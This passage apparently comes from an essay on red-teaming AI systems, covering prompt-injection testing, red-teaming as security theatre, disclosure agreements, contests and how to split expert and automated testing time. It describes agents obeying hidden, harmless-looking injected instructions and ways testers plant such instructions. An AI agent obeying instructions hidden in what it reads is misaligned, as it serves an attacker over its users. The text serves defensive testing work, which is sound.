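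Prompt injection falls between these cases. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* distinguishes resisting an injection from recognising that its instructions are harmful. An agent may ignore a hidden order to send passwords to a stranger because the order is obviously malicious, yet obey a hidden order that looks harmless. A scan that uses only blatant examples would miss this vulnerability. Testers can check for it by planting harmless instructions, such as one to add a particular word to a summary. They can also start from copies of real sessions to make the tests harder for the target to recognise. Neither step proves that the target behaves the same in real use, so a team should also compare its test results with what monitoring finds after release.

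### Red-teaming as reassurance

Feffer and colleagues (2024) ask whether red-teaming is a "silver bullet or security theater", the latter meaning visible precautions that reassure people without protecting them much. The second description is plausible because a developer usually decides what the testers may attack, how long they have and which results to publish. Feffer and colleagues found no agreement on any of these choices among the exercises they compared, so saying only that a red team tested a product tells the public very little.

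Automation could make the problem worse, because a company can truthfully say that its system withstood 100,000 attacks even if they were rewordings of ten old ones.

Red-teaming can make products safer, so it is wrong to dismiss the whole practice as theatre. After Microsoft's testers found a security hole in a video application, the developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. OpenAI retrained the Atlas agent after its automated attacker found a new class of prompt injection. However, these repairs don't show that an announcement of red-teaming is good evidence that some other product is safe.

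Sinha and colleagues propose a remedy from computer security, in which the developer and the red team agree in writing beforehand on the scope, the kind of attacker to imitate, and when to disclose the results. The developer would give legal protection to testers who act in good faith, and the testers would follow an agreed procedure for reporting what they find. Disclosure also helps other companies. Researchers once told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its model. OpenAI fixed it, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

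Outside judges also help. In the 2025 Gray Swan contest, AI systems made the first decision on each attack, and experts from the UK AI Security Institute could rule on appeals. AI developers sponsored the contest, so it was not fully independent, but they didn't control the verdicts alone. These arrangements would make it much harder to use red-teaming as mere reassurance, but they depend on developers accepting terms that could embarrass them.

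### Dividing the work

The Crucible data don't show that combining people and automation works best, though many writers recommend it. Users who relied only on programs solved 76.9% of their challenges, while those who mixed programs with manual work solved 63.1%. The mixed group may have faced harder challenges, or switched methods because the first one failed. The better argument for using both is that they miss different things. In the AgentDojo contest, people broke nine scenarios that the automated search did not, and at Crucible programs kept going long after most people would have stopped.

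A company with 40 hours of expert time to red-team its email assistant could have the experts spend the first ten working out what the assistant can reach, who might attack it and which outcomes would be serious. The experts would use those findings to write the objectives and the list of prohibited actions. PyRIT or a similar tool could then run thousands of probes overnight, using both stored attacks and an adaptive attacker.

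The experts could spend another 20 hours attacking the assistant. At the rate in *Render Before Reading*, they would make about 400 attempts, far too few to repeat what the software has done, so they should try objectives that the software failed to achieve, attacks that combine the assistant with other software, and conversations in which the user means no harm. The last ten hours would be enough to read 120 flagged conversations at five minutes each and decide which failures are serious. The evidence doesn't determine these proportions, and testing a medical chatbot would require a larger share of the hours for specialist review.

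Testers can use each successful human attack as a seed for automated variations and as a regression test, as was done with the 2025 contest entries. Automation also reduces how much disturbing material people have to read. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend that testers be able to step away from such work and get mental health support.

Developers also need a supply of new human attacks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Gray Swan held its prompt injection contest six times between late 2025 and August 2026. A company that can't run a contest could bring in a few outside testers before a major release and give them details of the defences, as Nasr and colleagues recommend. Real attackers may eventually learn those details anyway.
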